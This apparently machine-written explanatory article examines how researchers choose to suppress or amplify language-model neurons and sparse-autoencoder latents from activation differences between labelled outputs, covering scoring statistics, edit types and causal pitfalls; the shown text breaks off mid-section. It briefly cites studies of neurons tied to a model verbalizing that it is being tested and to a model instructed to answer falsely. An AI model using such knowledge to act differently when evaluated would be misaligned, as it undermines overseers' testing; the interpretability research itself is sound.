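# Choosing whether to suppress or amplify neurons from activation differences between labelled outputs

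## Neurons, labelled outputs and interventions

A common way to change what a language model writes without retraining it is to find internal units whose activity differs between two kinds of output, then turn those units down or up. Researchers label a set of outputs (correct or wrong, French or English), average each unit's activity under each label, and subtract one average from the other. They use the sign of the difference to choose which way to turn the unit.

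Suppose a model answers a few thousand trivia questions and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. One of the model's several hundred thousand neurons is more active, on average, during the wrong answers. Should someone who wants fewer wrong answers suppress that neuron?

A natural policy, the direction rule, is to suppress neurons whose activations are higher on unwanted outputs and amplify those whose activations are lower on them. This takes little extra computation, because the model has to produce the answers anyway and the only additions are logging activations, averaging and subtraction. Testing neurons directly takes far more computation. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so switching them off one at a time would mean regenerating every answer about 459,000 times. Gradients, which measure how fast a chosen output score changes when an activation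 changes slightly, give an estimate for all neurons at once. But they need a backward pass through the network and a score that varies smoothly, so they can't be computed directly from a mark of "wrong" on a finished answer.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, ran an experiment much like this one. They asked a model questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time, so that lucky guesses would not count as knowledge. They then used a classifier to find the neurons whose contributions best distinguished wrong answers from right ones, usually fewer than one neuron in a thousand. To test whether these neurons affected the model's behaviour, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 and measured what changed.

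### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a long vector, passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, and converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

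The residual stream runs between the blocks. It is the vector at each token position that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, we can identify what a single part of the model added to it. The effect of that contribution on the final scores is harder to isolate, because later layers take it as input and their outputs depend on it.

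Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP. The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, uses the weights to combine information from their streams, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP contains the neurons and processes each position separately.

### What a gated neuron adds

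Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one token position, after the model rescales it, and $j$ indexes the layer's neurons. The activation $a_j$ is a single number that the model computes at each token. The output vector $w_j$ has as many entries as $x$ and stays fixed after training. So each neuron always changes the residual stream along the same line, and its activation sets the size and direction of the change.

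In most recent models the neurons are gated, meaning the activation is a product of two factors, $a_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$, where the vectors $g_j$ and $u_j$ are fixed input weights. The function $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces strongly negative ones to nearly zero, so the gate factor largely determines whether the neuron is on, and the other factor determines the sign of its activation. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector on one token and subtract it on another.

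This makes the phrase "more active" ambiguous. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both $u_j$ and $w_j$ does not change the neuron's behaviour. If a neuron averages −2 on wrong answers and −1 on right ones, its activation is lower on wrong answers, so someone following the direction rule would amplify it. Reversing the two signs changes the averages to 2 and 1, so they would suppress it instead, although the network computes the same thing. For such neurons, the rule's result depends on the choice of signs until someone chooses a measure of size. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each neuron on the length of the vector it adds relative to the whole layer's output, a score that is never negative.

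The neuron's output vector provides a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on any recording. Multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Feng and colleagues did this for one neuron in the model QwQ-32B, setting the sign to match the direction its activation shifts when the model writes that it is being tested. With that sign, the tokens the neuron promoted most included "test", "testing" and "tests".

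It is easy to infer too much from such a list. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, searched four models for components whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then measured each one's effect on the model's true-or-false verdicts. One or two neurons per model accounted for just over half of the total effect. Some of the other components had no effect, and some worked against the verdict.

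### Units other than neurons

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that is active on Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. A difference in such a neuron's average activation between labelled outputs could come from any of these.

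Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and a strength that is zero on most inputs. Like a neuron, a latent contributes a varying number times a fixed vector. In the usual designs its strength is never negative, which removes the ambiguity of sign.

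The cleaning is imperfect, though. Tahimic and Cheng's best latent for predicting incorrect code also responded to foreign-language text, and the rebuilt vector only approximates the original. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder whose rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

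"Unit" covers all of these: any internal element that a researcher can change singly, whether neuron, attention head or latent.

### Where the labels come from

Answers to trivia questions can be checked against an answer key. Code can be checked with tests, and Tahimic and Cheng counted a program as correct only if it passed all three of its tests. Some tasks need experts to provide the labels. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians independently label 400 patient messages as hazardous or benign, and counted a model's reply as a miss if it failed to flag a hazard.

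When human labelling would take too long, another model labels the outputs. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model with web search checks each name or other entity in a long answer. A human annotator who rechecked 50 of them agreed with the model on 84%. Random labelling errors mostly shrink the difference between the two groups' average activations. Systematic errors can do more harm. If the labelling model tends to mark unfamiliar names as false, a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names will look like one that responds to falsehood.

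A label may apply to a whole response, a sentence or a single token, and the choice affects which activations are averaged. A test suite, for example, can only label a program as a whole. Feng and colleagues labelled sentences, comparing those in which the model remarks that it is being tested with the rest of the same texts. Gao and colleagues started with labels on whole responses, then had GPT-4o mark the tokens that state the answer, because phrases such as "The answer is" occur in both right and wrong responses.

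The timing of the recording also matters. Tahimic and Cheng recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so no unit could be reacting to a bug already in the text. Recordings made partway through an answer don't rule this out, because a transformer takes each token it has written as input for the next step. A neuron that is active midway through a wrong name may be responding to the first half of that name.

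Labels can also correlate with something much broader than the property they name. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025), incorrect answers activated substantially more neurons than correct ones, even after the same number of tokens. The neuron in the trivia example could be more active on wrong answers simply because many neurons are.

### Ways of changing a unit

Zeroing sets a unit's activation to 0, so the unit adds nothing to the residual stream. Scaling multiplies the activation by a chosen factor. Factors below 1 weaken the unit and factors above 1 strengthen it. Mean replacement fixes the activation at its average over a reference set of texts. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. This vector is often the difference between the average residual streams under two labels.

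These edits have different effects. Suppose the trivia neuron averages 1.2 on wrong answers and 1.0 on right ones. Zeroing it removes the difference of 0.2, but also the 1.0 that the neuron was contributing to right answers. Mean replacement at 1.0 removes the difference and preserves the average contribution to right answers. It also makes it unnecessary to choose between suppressing and amplifying, since it moves each neuron towards the reference whether it started above or below. Feng and colleagues used it for this reason, on neurons of both signs.

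Suppressing or amplifying any set of neurons disturbs the model somewhat. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen neurons, usually from the same layers, and attribute to the selected neurons only the effect beyond that of this control.

### Predicting a label and changing an output

All of this work concerns whether a unit predicts the label and whether changing the unit changes the output. Researchers can answer the first question from recordings, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from activations. Only an intervention can settle the second. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using probes to show that information is present and to suggest what to test next, but advises against citing them as evidence that the model uses the information.

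Activations can predict a label well even when changing them does not change the model's output. Basu and colleagues reported that a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards. The researchers found 3,695 latents associated with hazard and fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 misses and spoiled none of the 65 correct detections. Because the edit had no effect on either group, it may have been too weak, so the result is poor evidence that those latents play no part.

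The problem in the opening example also appears in later work on the kind of neuron that Gao and colleagues identified. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that zeroing such neurons in three models changed the rate of false answers by 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), zeroing nine neurons associated with wrong answers in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 0.496 to 0.472, rather than raising it. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers gave 0.482, so more than half of the drop may come from the general effect of interfering with the model.

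Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked its latents by how closely each lined up with a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two rankings had little in common. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%.

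In a run on 800 statements, removing even the effective latents did not raise accuracy under the instruction to deceive, which had been 0.40. The removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of whether the statements were true.

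## From a difference in means to a choice to suppress or amplify

The direction rule uses the difference between two average activations to choose an edit. The edit usually multiplies an activation by a factor, which moves it towards or away from zero. If a unit is never negative, as with most sparse autoencoder latents, moving its activation towards zero always lowers it, so suppression corrects an activation that is too high. A gated neuron's activation can be negative, and then suppression can raise an activation that was already too high. For example, an average of −0.8 is higher than one of −1.4, but moving −0.8 towards zero raises it further.

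Whether this happens depends on the procedure. Researchers collect outputs, label them, choose which tokens to record, average the activations, compute a score for each unit, select some units and intervene on them. Several of these steps can reverse or discard the sign of the difference.

### From many activations to one number

A neuron has an activation at every token, so an answer of 200 tokens gives 200 numbers for each neuron. Gao and colleagues averaged these over the tokens that state the answer and separately over all the others, which gave two numbers per neuron for each response. Feng and colleagues instead pooled every token from the labelled sentences, so a long sentence counts for more than a short one. For QwQ-32B, only 147 sentences had the label of interest. The comparison sentences came from the same texts, so a neuron that responds only to their topic should have a similar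 mean activation in both groups.

Another option is to keep only each neuron's highest value anywhere in a text. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments written by people. Its scores therefore show which neurons respond when a model reads toxic text, although the aim was to change what the model writes.

Comparing average activations instead of peak activations can reverse the sign of the difference. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on one token of a 20-token toxic comment and 0 on the rest, while on a harmless comment it is 1 on every token. Its peak is higher on the toxic comment (6 against 1), but its average is lower (0.3 against 1). Someone following the direction rule would suppress the neuron after comparing peaks and amplify it after comparing averages.

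### Scores built from the two averages

Write $\bar a_{j,W}$ for neuron $j$'s average on wrong outputs and $\bar a_{j,R}$ for its average on right ones. The difference in means is

$$\delta_j = \bar a_{j,W} - \bar a_{j,R}$$

A positive value means the neuron's mean activation is higher on wrong outputs. The order of subtraction is a convention, and swapping the labels reverses every sign.

Some neurons vary much more than others, so a large δ may be unremarkable. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing by the pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how much the neuron varies within each label:

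$$d_j = \frac{\delta_j}{s_j}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{(n_W-1)s_{j,W}^2 + (n_R-1)s_{j,R}^2}{n_W+n_R-2}}$$

Here $n_W$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of examples, and $s_{j,W}$ and $s_{j,R}$ are the standard deviations under each label. A d of 0.5 means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart. The t-statistic divides instead by the uncertainty in the difference:

$$t_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\sqrt{s_{j,W}^2/n_W + s_{j,R}^2/n_R}}$$

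Both denominators are positive, so d and t have the same sign as δ. With $n$ examples under each label, $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, so the two scores rank neurons in the same order. For a given d, however, t grows with $n$. A d of 0.1 gives a t of about 2.2 with 1,000 examples per label and about 22 with 100,000. Counting each token as an example quickly produces totals this large, but tokens from the same text are not independent, so the larger t overstates the evidence.

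t and δ are also sure to have the same sign only if both use averages over all the examples. Tahimic and Cheng computed their t-statistic from non-zero activations only. Consider a latent that is active on 10% of wrong programs, at a strength of 5, and on 50% of right programs, at a strength of 2. When active, it is stronger on wrong programs, so t is positive. Over all programs, it averages 0.5 on wrong ones and 1.0 on right ones, so δ is −0.5.

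A simpler comparison ignores strength and counts how often a unit is active. If $f_{j,W}$ is the share of wrong outputs on which the activation is above zero, and $f_{j,R}$ is the share of right ones, the difference in firing frequency is

$$f_{j,W} - f_{j,R}$$

It is −0.4 for the latent just described. Tahimic and Cheng used t to choose latents for predicting errors and firing frequency to choose latents for steering. They reasoned that a latent active almost exclusively under one label could be changed without disturbing outputs under the other. The best latents they found were far from exclusive, with frequency differences of 0.22 for correct code and 0.20 for incorrect code.

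With more than two labels, a single subtraction no longer works. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron was active in each of 18 languages, rescaled the frequencies to sum to 1, and computed their entropy:

$$-\sum_k p_{j,k} \log p_{j,k}$$

Here $p_{j,k}$ is neuron $j$'s rescaled frequency for language $k$. Low entropy means the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. Entropy has no sign, so it identifies a specialised neuron but not the language it belongs to, which has to be read from the frequencies.

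Counting activations above zero works for latents, but for gated neurons the count depends on the arbitrary choice of signs that Gerstner and Schütze pointed out. Reversing the signs turns a neuron that is positive on 30% of tokens into one that is positive on 70%. Rahmanisa and colleagues recorded only the gate factor, the output of the activation function, which this reversal does not change. But the gate factor alone does not show whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

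Averages are also sensitive to a few extreme values. AUROC, computed for one neuron at a time, uses only the order of the activations. Rank all the outputs by the neuron's activation, from lowest to highest, and let $R_{j,W}$ be the sum of the ranks of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_j = \frac{R_{j,W} - n_W(n_W+1)/2}{n_W\, n_R}$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is the dividing point, as zero is for δ. Above 0.5, a random wrong output usually has a higher activation than a random right one. δ and AUROC can lead to opposite choices. If a neuron's activation is 0 on nine wrong outputs, 20 on the tenth, and 1 on all ten right outputs, δ is +1 and AUROC is 0.1. Suppressing the neuron because of δ would be a response to one example, since its activation on the other nine wrong outputs is lower than on any right one.

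### Contribution scores and probe weights

A neuron with a high activation may still add little to the residual stream if its output vector is short. Gao and colleagues' score for the length of a neuron's contribution relative to the layer's output, known as CETT, allows for this. At a single token it is

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert \sum_k a_k w_k\rVert}$$

The numerator of CETT contains $|a_j|$, so activations of 3 and −3 get the same score, although one adds the neuron's output vector and the other subtracts it. A neuron whose activation is 3 on half the wrong answers, −3 on the other half and 0 on right answers has a δ of zero but a much higher CETT on wrong answers than on right ones.

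So a higher CETT means that the neuron's activation is further from zero or that the rest of the layer is adding less, not necessarily that the activation is higher. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier detected false medical answers almost equally well from CETT and from the gate factor alone. Detection accuracy therefore gives little guidance on which measure to use when choosing whether to suppress or amplify a neuron.

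The scores so far treat each neuron separately. A sparse probe considers all of them together. It predicts the label from a weighted sum of the neurons' measurements:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

Here $x$ contains one measurement per neuron and $\theta$ contains the weights. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$, which drives most weights to exactly zero. If a neuron's weight is positive, increasing its measurement while holding the others fixed makes a prediction of "wrong" more likely. Because the other measurements are held fixed, the weight can have a different sign from the neuron's difference in means.

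Gao and colleagues trained such a probe on CETT averages. They labelled the answer tokens of wrong responses 1 and all other tokens, including the answer tokens of right responses, 0. A neuron that contributes more whenever the model produces any answer should therefore not get a large positive weight. Their paper also shows how easily the sign can be reversed. Its printed formula gives the label 1 to right responses, so anyone who implemented it literally would select neurons associated with correct answers. The surrounding text gives the intended labels.

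When a probe selects from 1.77 million neurons using far fewer examples, its selection can depend on which examples are in the training set. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, a study of invented references. They trained a separate probe for each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors, and added a small penalty on squared weights so that training would be less likely to drop one of two similar neurons arbitrarily. They then refitted each probe on 20 random half-samples and kept the neurons selected in more than 60% of them. Between 30 and 224 neurons with positive weights survived, depending on the part of the reference. None survived when the researchers shuffled the labels. This is good evidence that the associations are real, but it doesn't show whether the neurons cause the errors.

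### Selecting units with and without the sign

Once every unit has a score, researchers keep either one end of the ranking or both. Suau and colleagues kept only neurons with an AUROC above 0.5 for toxic text, and *SGM* (2025), which adapts their method to models that also take images, sets a higher threshold. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) takes the K latents with the largest value of $f_{pos} - f_{neg}$, the difference in firing frequency between texts with and without a wanted property. Both Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues kept units with positive probe weights. All units taken from one end of the ranking have the same sign, so the same edit can be appropriate for all of them.

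This kind of selection implements only half of the direction rule, because Gao and colleagues left neurons with negative weights alone. They amplified the same neurons they had suppressed, to test whether the unwanted behaviour would increase. *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024) uses both halves. Its method strengthens a trait by raising the activation of neurons that score positively for it and deactivating those that score negatively, and weakens the trait by doing the reverse. The size of each increase depends on the neuron's score and on the 95th percentile of its usual activation, which keeps the edit in proportion to the neuron's normal range.

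To keep neurons with large differences in either direction, researchers can rank them by the size of the difference and ignore its sign. Feng and colleagues ranked neurons by $|d|$ and took between 1,000 and 30,000 from the top. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked them by $\max(\text{AUROC}, 1-\text{AUROC})$, which gives a score of 0.8 to neurons with an AUROC of either 0.8 or 0.2. Both scores measure how well a neuron separates the labels, but neither records the direction, so the resulting list mixes neurons that the direction rule would suppress with neurons that it would amplify. Multiplying all their activations by 0.5 would suppress every neuron on the list, including those the rule would amplify. The researcher therefore has to check each neuron's sign or choose an edit that works for both groups.

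*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method keeps only neurons whose average activation is positive on correct reasoning and negative on incorrect reasoning, or the reverse, and ranks them by the size of their score. Zero lies between the two averages for these neurons, so zeroing one moves a typical activation part of the way towards the other label's average.

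The number of selected units is usually a compromise between including enough relevant units and limiting damage to the model. Gao and colleagues chose the probe's penalty to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Their final list therefore depends on both recordings and an intervention, which helped to exclude sets of neurons whose suppression damaged the model's answers.

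### What each edit does to an activation

The common edits are short to write down:

$$a \to \alpha a, \qquad a \to 0, \qquad a \to m, \qquad a \to a + c, \qquad h \to h + c\,v$$

The interventions are scaling an activation by a factor α, setting it to zero, replacing it with a fixed value such as a class mean $m$, adding a constant $c$ to it, and steering the residual stream $h$ along a vector $v$.

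For a neuron with a positive δ, the direction rule requires lowering the activation $a$ on wrong outputs. Scaling by α changes the activation by $(\alpha-1)a$, so suppressing the neuron (α below 1) lowers a positive activation but raises a negative one towards zero. Amplifying it (α above 1) raises a positive activation but lowers a negative one further. The method in *CANS* (2026) accounts for this by amplifying a neuron when the sum over tokens of its activation times its gradient is positive, without using a class difference.

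Where in the neuron the scaling takes place also matters. Suau and colleagues multiplied by

$$\alpha_j = 2(1-\text{AUROC}_j)$$

which leaves a neuron unchanged at an AUROC of 0.5, halves it at 0.75 and silences it at 1. They scaled the input to the activation function rather than its output. In an ungated network this makes negative values fairly harmless, because halving an input of −4 gives −2 and the function turns both into something close to zero.

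Replacing a neuron's activation with its average on right outputs does not depend on the activation's sign. Feng and colleagues showed that, over the recorded tokens, this changes the activation by $-\delta$ on average under the unwanted label and by zero on average under the other, although single activations can move in either direction. It also makes the neuron constant, which removes any useful variation unrelated to the label.

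Adding a constant keeps the variation. It is also a form of steering, since adding $c$ to neuron $j$'s activation adds $c\,w_j$ to the residual stream. The same reasoning extends to a whole layer. Because an MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, the difference between its average outputs under the two labels is

$$\sum_j \delta_j w_j$$

Subtracting this vector has the same effect on the stream as subtracting $\delta_j$ from the activation of every neuron $j$ in the layer. The vector also doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign convention of a gated neuron, because reversing the convention reverses both $\delta_j$ and $w_j$ and leaves their product unchanged.

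Difference-in-means steering applies this idea to the entire residual stream, which also includes the contributions of attention and earlier layers:

$$v = \bar h_{pos} - \bar h_{neg}$$

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes $v$ from 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that do not, and compares this with using a probe's weights as the vector. Sparse autoencoder methods build $v$ from latents. Tahimic and Cheng added one latent's direction, with $c$ set to 29 for the latent linked to correct code and 287 for the one linked to incorrect code. *From Black Box to Controller* sets each selected latent to its mean strength and the rest to zero, then converts the result into a vector. In all these methods, the sign of $c$ determines whether the model moves towards the labelled property or away from it.

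Published descriptions often leave unclear which edit the researchers made. Rahmanisa and colleagues compared four ways of "amplifying" a neuron. Two replaced its activation with the median or the maximum of its sentence averages in the target language, one replaced it with its maximum in the current sentence, and one added that maximum to the existing value. They also compared two ways of "deactivating" a neuron, setting its activation to 0 or to its 10th percentile, which can have very different effects. When Gemma 2 2B processed Indonesian sentences, setting its English neurons to 0 made the English answer relatively more likely in every test case, while setting them to the 10th percentile did so in only 10% of cases. English was an extreme case, and for Tamil neither edit had this effect. A likely reason for the difference is that the activation function returns small negative numbers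 for moderately negative inputs, so zero can be above a neuron's resting level.

Adding a multiple of a class mean can move a neuron's activation away from that mean. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) defines activating a neuron as $a \to a + \beta\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is its average activation on sentences of the target type. If that average is −0.8 and the neuron is currently at −1.4, a β of 0.5 moves it to −1.8, further from that average. Adding a multiple of the difference between the two class averages would avoid this.

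### Three neurons

This example has three neurons, and the goal is to make wrong outputs less likely. We check only whether each edit moves the activation in the direction the direction rule implies, not whether the rule is right about that neuron.

Neuron A averages 1.2 on wrong outputs and 0.5 on right ones, so δ is +0.7 and the rule is to suppress it. Zeroing the neuron lowers a typical activation, as intended, but takes it below the average of 0.5 on right outputs. Multiplying by 0.42 instead would bring an activation of 1.2 down to about 0.5.

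Neuron B averages −0.8 on wrong outputs and −1.4 on right ones. Its δ is +0.6, so the rule is again to suppress it, which should mean moving it down from −0.8 towards −1.4. Zeroing instead raises it to 0, which is above both averages and further from its usual value on right outputs. Replacing the activation with −1.4 or subtracting 0.6 has the intended effect.

CETT leads to a different choice for neuron B. If the neuron stays negative and the layer's total output is similar under both labels, the neuron's contribution is smaller on wrong outputs, because −0.8 is closer to zero than −1.4. The direction rule applied to CETT would therefore amplify the neuron, and multiplying by 1.75 takes −0.8 to −1.4. CETT and scaling are consistent because both depend on distance from zero. The mistake is to choose the direction from δ and then apply it by multiplication.

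Neuron C averages 0.3 on wrong outputs and 0.9 on right ones. Its δ is −0.6, so the rule is to amplify it. Doubling its activations raises the average on wrong outputs from 0.3 to 0.6, but it also doubles the neuron's spread and pushes negative activations the wrong way. Many activations can be negative even when the average is 0.3, and on a token where the neuron is at −0.2, doubling takes it to −0.4. Adding 0.6 instead raises every activation by the same amount, so −0.2 becomes 0.4.

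Before scaling a neuron, a researcher therefore needs the two averages as well as their difference, and preferably the share of activations that are negative. The table lists which edits suit each score. In every row, a positive score means "higher on wrong outputs" in the sense that row gives, and the aim is to reduce what the score measures.

| Score | What a positive sign means | Edits that move the unit the intended way |
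|---|---|---|
| δ, Cohen's d, or t over all examples | The average activation is higher on wrong outputs | Subtract a multiple of δ, or replace with the average on right outputs; scale down or zero only if activations are positive |
| t over non-zero activations | The unit is stronger on wrong outputs when it is active at all | For latents, scale down; check δ first, since its sign may differ |
| Difference in firing frequency | The unit is active on more of the wrong outputs | For latents, zero or subtract the latent's direction; for gated neurons, check both averages first |
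| AUROC minus 0.5 | The activation usually ranks higher on wrong outputs | The same edits as for δ, if δ has the same sign |
| \|d\| or max(AUROC, 1−AUROC) | None, because the score has no direction | Replace with the average on right outputs, or look up the sign of δ for each unit |
| Difference in CETT | The neuron's share of the layer's output is larger on wrong outputs | Scale down or zero, whatever the activation's sign |
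| Sparse probe weight | A larger measurement makes "wrong" more likely, with the others fixed | Scale down if the probe used CETT; use the edits for δ if it used signed activations |
| Difference vector $v$, wrong minus right | None for the vector as a whole; it points from right outputs towards wrong ones | Add $c\,v$ with $c$ negative |

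## What the sign of a difference in means can and cannot show

An edit can move an activation as the direction rule requires and still make the unwanted output more likely, because the result depends on how later layers respond to the unit. Let $F$ measure how strongly the model favours the unwanted output, such as the log-probability of a wrong answer minus that of the right one. $F$ varies smoothly with the activations, and on average it is higher on outputs labelled wrong than on outputs labelled right.

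### The effect of a small edit

Suppose an edit changes the activation of unit $j$ by $\Delta a_j$. If the changes are small, then

$$F(a+\Delta a)-F(a)\;\approx\;\sum_j \Delta a_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

Each term is the first-order effect of editing one unit, which is the change in its activation multiplied by the derivative of $F$ with respect to that activation. For a neuron, this derivative, $\partial F/\partial a_j$, is the dot product of the output vector $w_j$ with the gradient of $F$ in the residual stream. It includes the neuron's direct effect on the token scores and its indirect effect through later layers. If the edit applies to several tokens, the sum has a term for each unit at each token.

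To follow the direction rule, a researcher subtracts a positive multiple of δ from the activation, so $\Delta a_j=-c\,\delta_j$. The predicted change in $F$ is

$$-c\sum_j \delta_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

For a single unit, this is a reduction only if $\delta_j$ and the gradient have the same sign. We can compute $\delta_j$ by averaging recorded activations, but the gradient depends on the rest of the network, which the averaging doesn't use.

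A gated neuron's sign convention is arbitrary. Reversing it flips the signs of both $\delta_j$ and the gradient but leaves their product unchanged, so only the product can show which edit lowers $F$.

If the researcher scales the activation by α instead, $\Delta a_j=(\alpha-1)a_j$ and the first-order effect is

$$(\alpha-1)\,a_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

The estimated effect of zeroing a neuron depends on its mean activation and gradient, not on the difference in means, δ. One neuron might average 10.1 on wrong outputs and 10.0 on right ones, and another 0.1 and 0, so both have a δ of 0.1. If both also have a gradient of 0.2, zeroing the first lowers $F$ on wrong outputs by about 2.02, and zeroing the second lowers it by about 0.02.

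The rule is better justified for whole layers than for single units. Suppose $F$ is a weighted sum of the activations of all the units that affect it. The average of $F$ on wrong outputs minus its average on right ones is then exactly $\sum_j\delta_j\,\partial F/\partial a_j$. This sum is positive because $F$ is higher on average on wrong outputs, so subtracting the same positive multiple of $\delta_j$ from each unit $j$ at once must lower $F$.

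A positive total can still include negative terms. For example, if ten units each have a δ of 1, and seven have a gradient of 0.1 and three of −0.2, the total is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Subtracting δ from all ten lowers $F$ by 0.1. Subtracting it from the seven alone lowers $F$ by 0.7, and subtracting it from the three alone raises $F$ by 0.6. So an edit to a large group can work even if the rule is wrong for many of its members, and the same edit may fail on a subset.

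### Four structures with the same difference in means

Let $u$ be 1 on wrong outputs and 0 on right ones. It stands for whatever makes the model go wrong, such as a hard question. Suppose a unit's activation $a$ equals $u$. Its mean is then 1 higher on wrong outputs than on right ones, so $\delta=+1$ and the direction rule is to suppress the unit. Whether suppressing it helps depends on why the unit is active.

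The unit may cause the wrong output. For example, a neuron could do this if its output vector promotes a famous but incorrect name. If $F=a$, then $F$ is 1 on wrong outputs and zeroing the unit lowers $F$ to 0, so the rule gives the right edit.

The unit and the wrong output may instead have a common cause. A hard question might activate a neuron that responds to obscure names, and the model might separately lack the answer. With $F=2u$, the score on wrong outputs is 2 whether the unit is on or off, so zeroing the unit does not change the score. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same ambiguity for refusals. If the activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, they may be producing the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, and observation alone cannot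 distinguish the two.

A third possibility is that the unit responds to a wrong name the model has already written. The name then causes the activation, so suppressing the unit cannot change that name.

Finally, the unit may work against the wrong output. Suppose a hard question pushes the model towards a guess and also activates a neuron that makes guesses less likely. The neuron is most active on wrong outputs because in those cases the push was too strong for it to counteract. Similarly, people who take painkillers are, on average, in more pain than people who don't. With $F=2u-a$, the score on wrong outputs is 2 − 1 = 1, and zeroing the unit raises it to 2, so the direction rule makes the problem worse. Some of the components that Ahmad and colleagues measured did oppose the model's verdict.

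Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which of these explanations a class difference in brain recordings can rule out, depending on when the activity occurs. Activity that precedes a response cannot be an effect of it, so if the activity differs between responses, it either helps to cause the response or shares a cause with it. If activity follows a randomly assigned stimulus and differs between stimuli, it must be an effect of the stimulus.

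These rules cover whether a causal link exists, not its sign, so a unit that opposes the response counts as a cause of it. Weichwald and colleagues also conclude that activity that does not differ between responses is not a cause, on the assumption that two variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure requires it. A neuron that pushes towards a wrong answer by the same amount on every prompt violates this assumption. Its δ is zero because its activation never changes, yet zeroing it would lower $F$.

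### Recording before the answer or during it

The timing rule favours recording at the last token of the prompt, as Tahimic and Cheng did, because no unit can be responding to the answer yet. But a transformer's activations depend only on the text so far. If random sampling leads the model to answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, the activations at the last prompt token are identical, so a contrast at this position can only compare different prompts.

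The consequence is easy to derive. Let $a(x)$ be a unit's activation at the last token of prompt $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model answers that prompt wrongly. With the same number of samples from every prompt, the expected difference in means is

$$\delta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the overall error rate and the covariance is taken across prompts. So δ is positive for any unit that tends to be more active on prompts with high error rates, for whatever reason.

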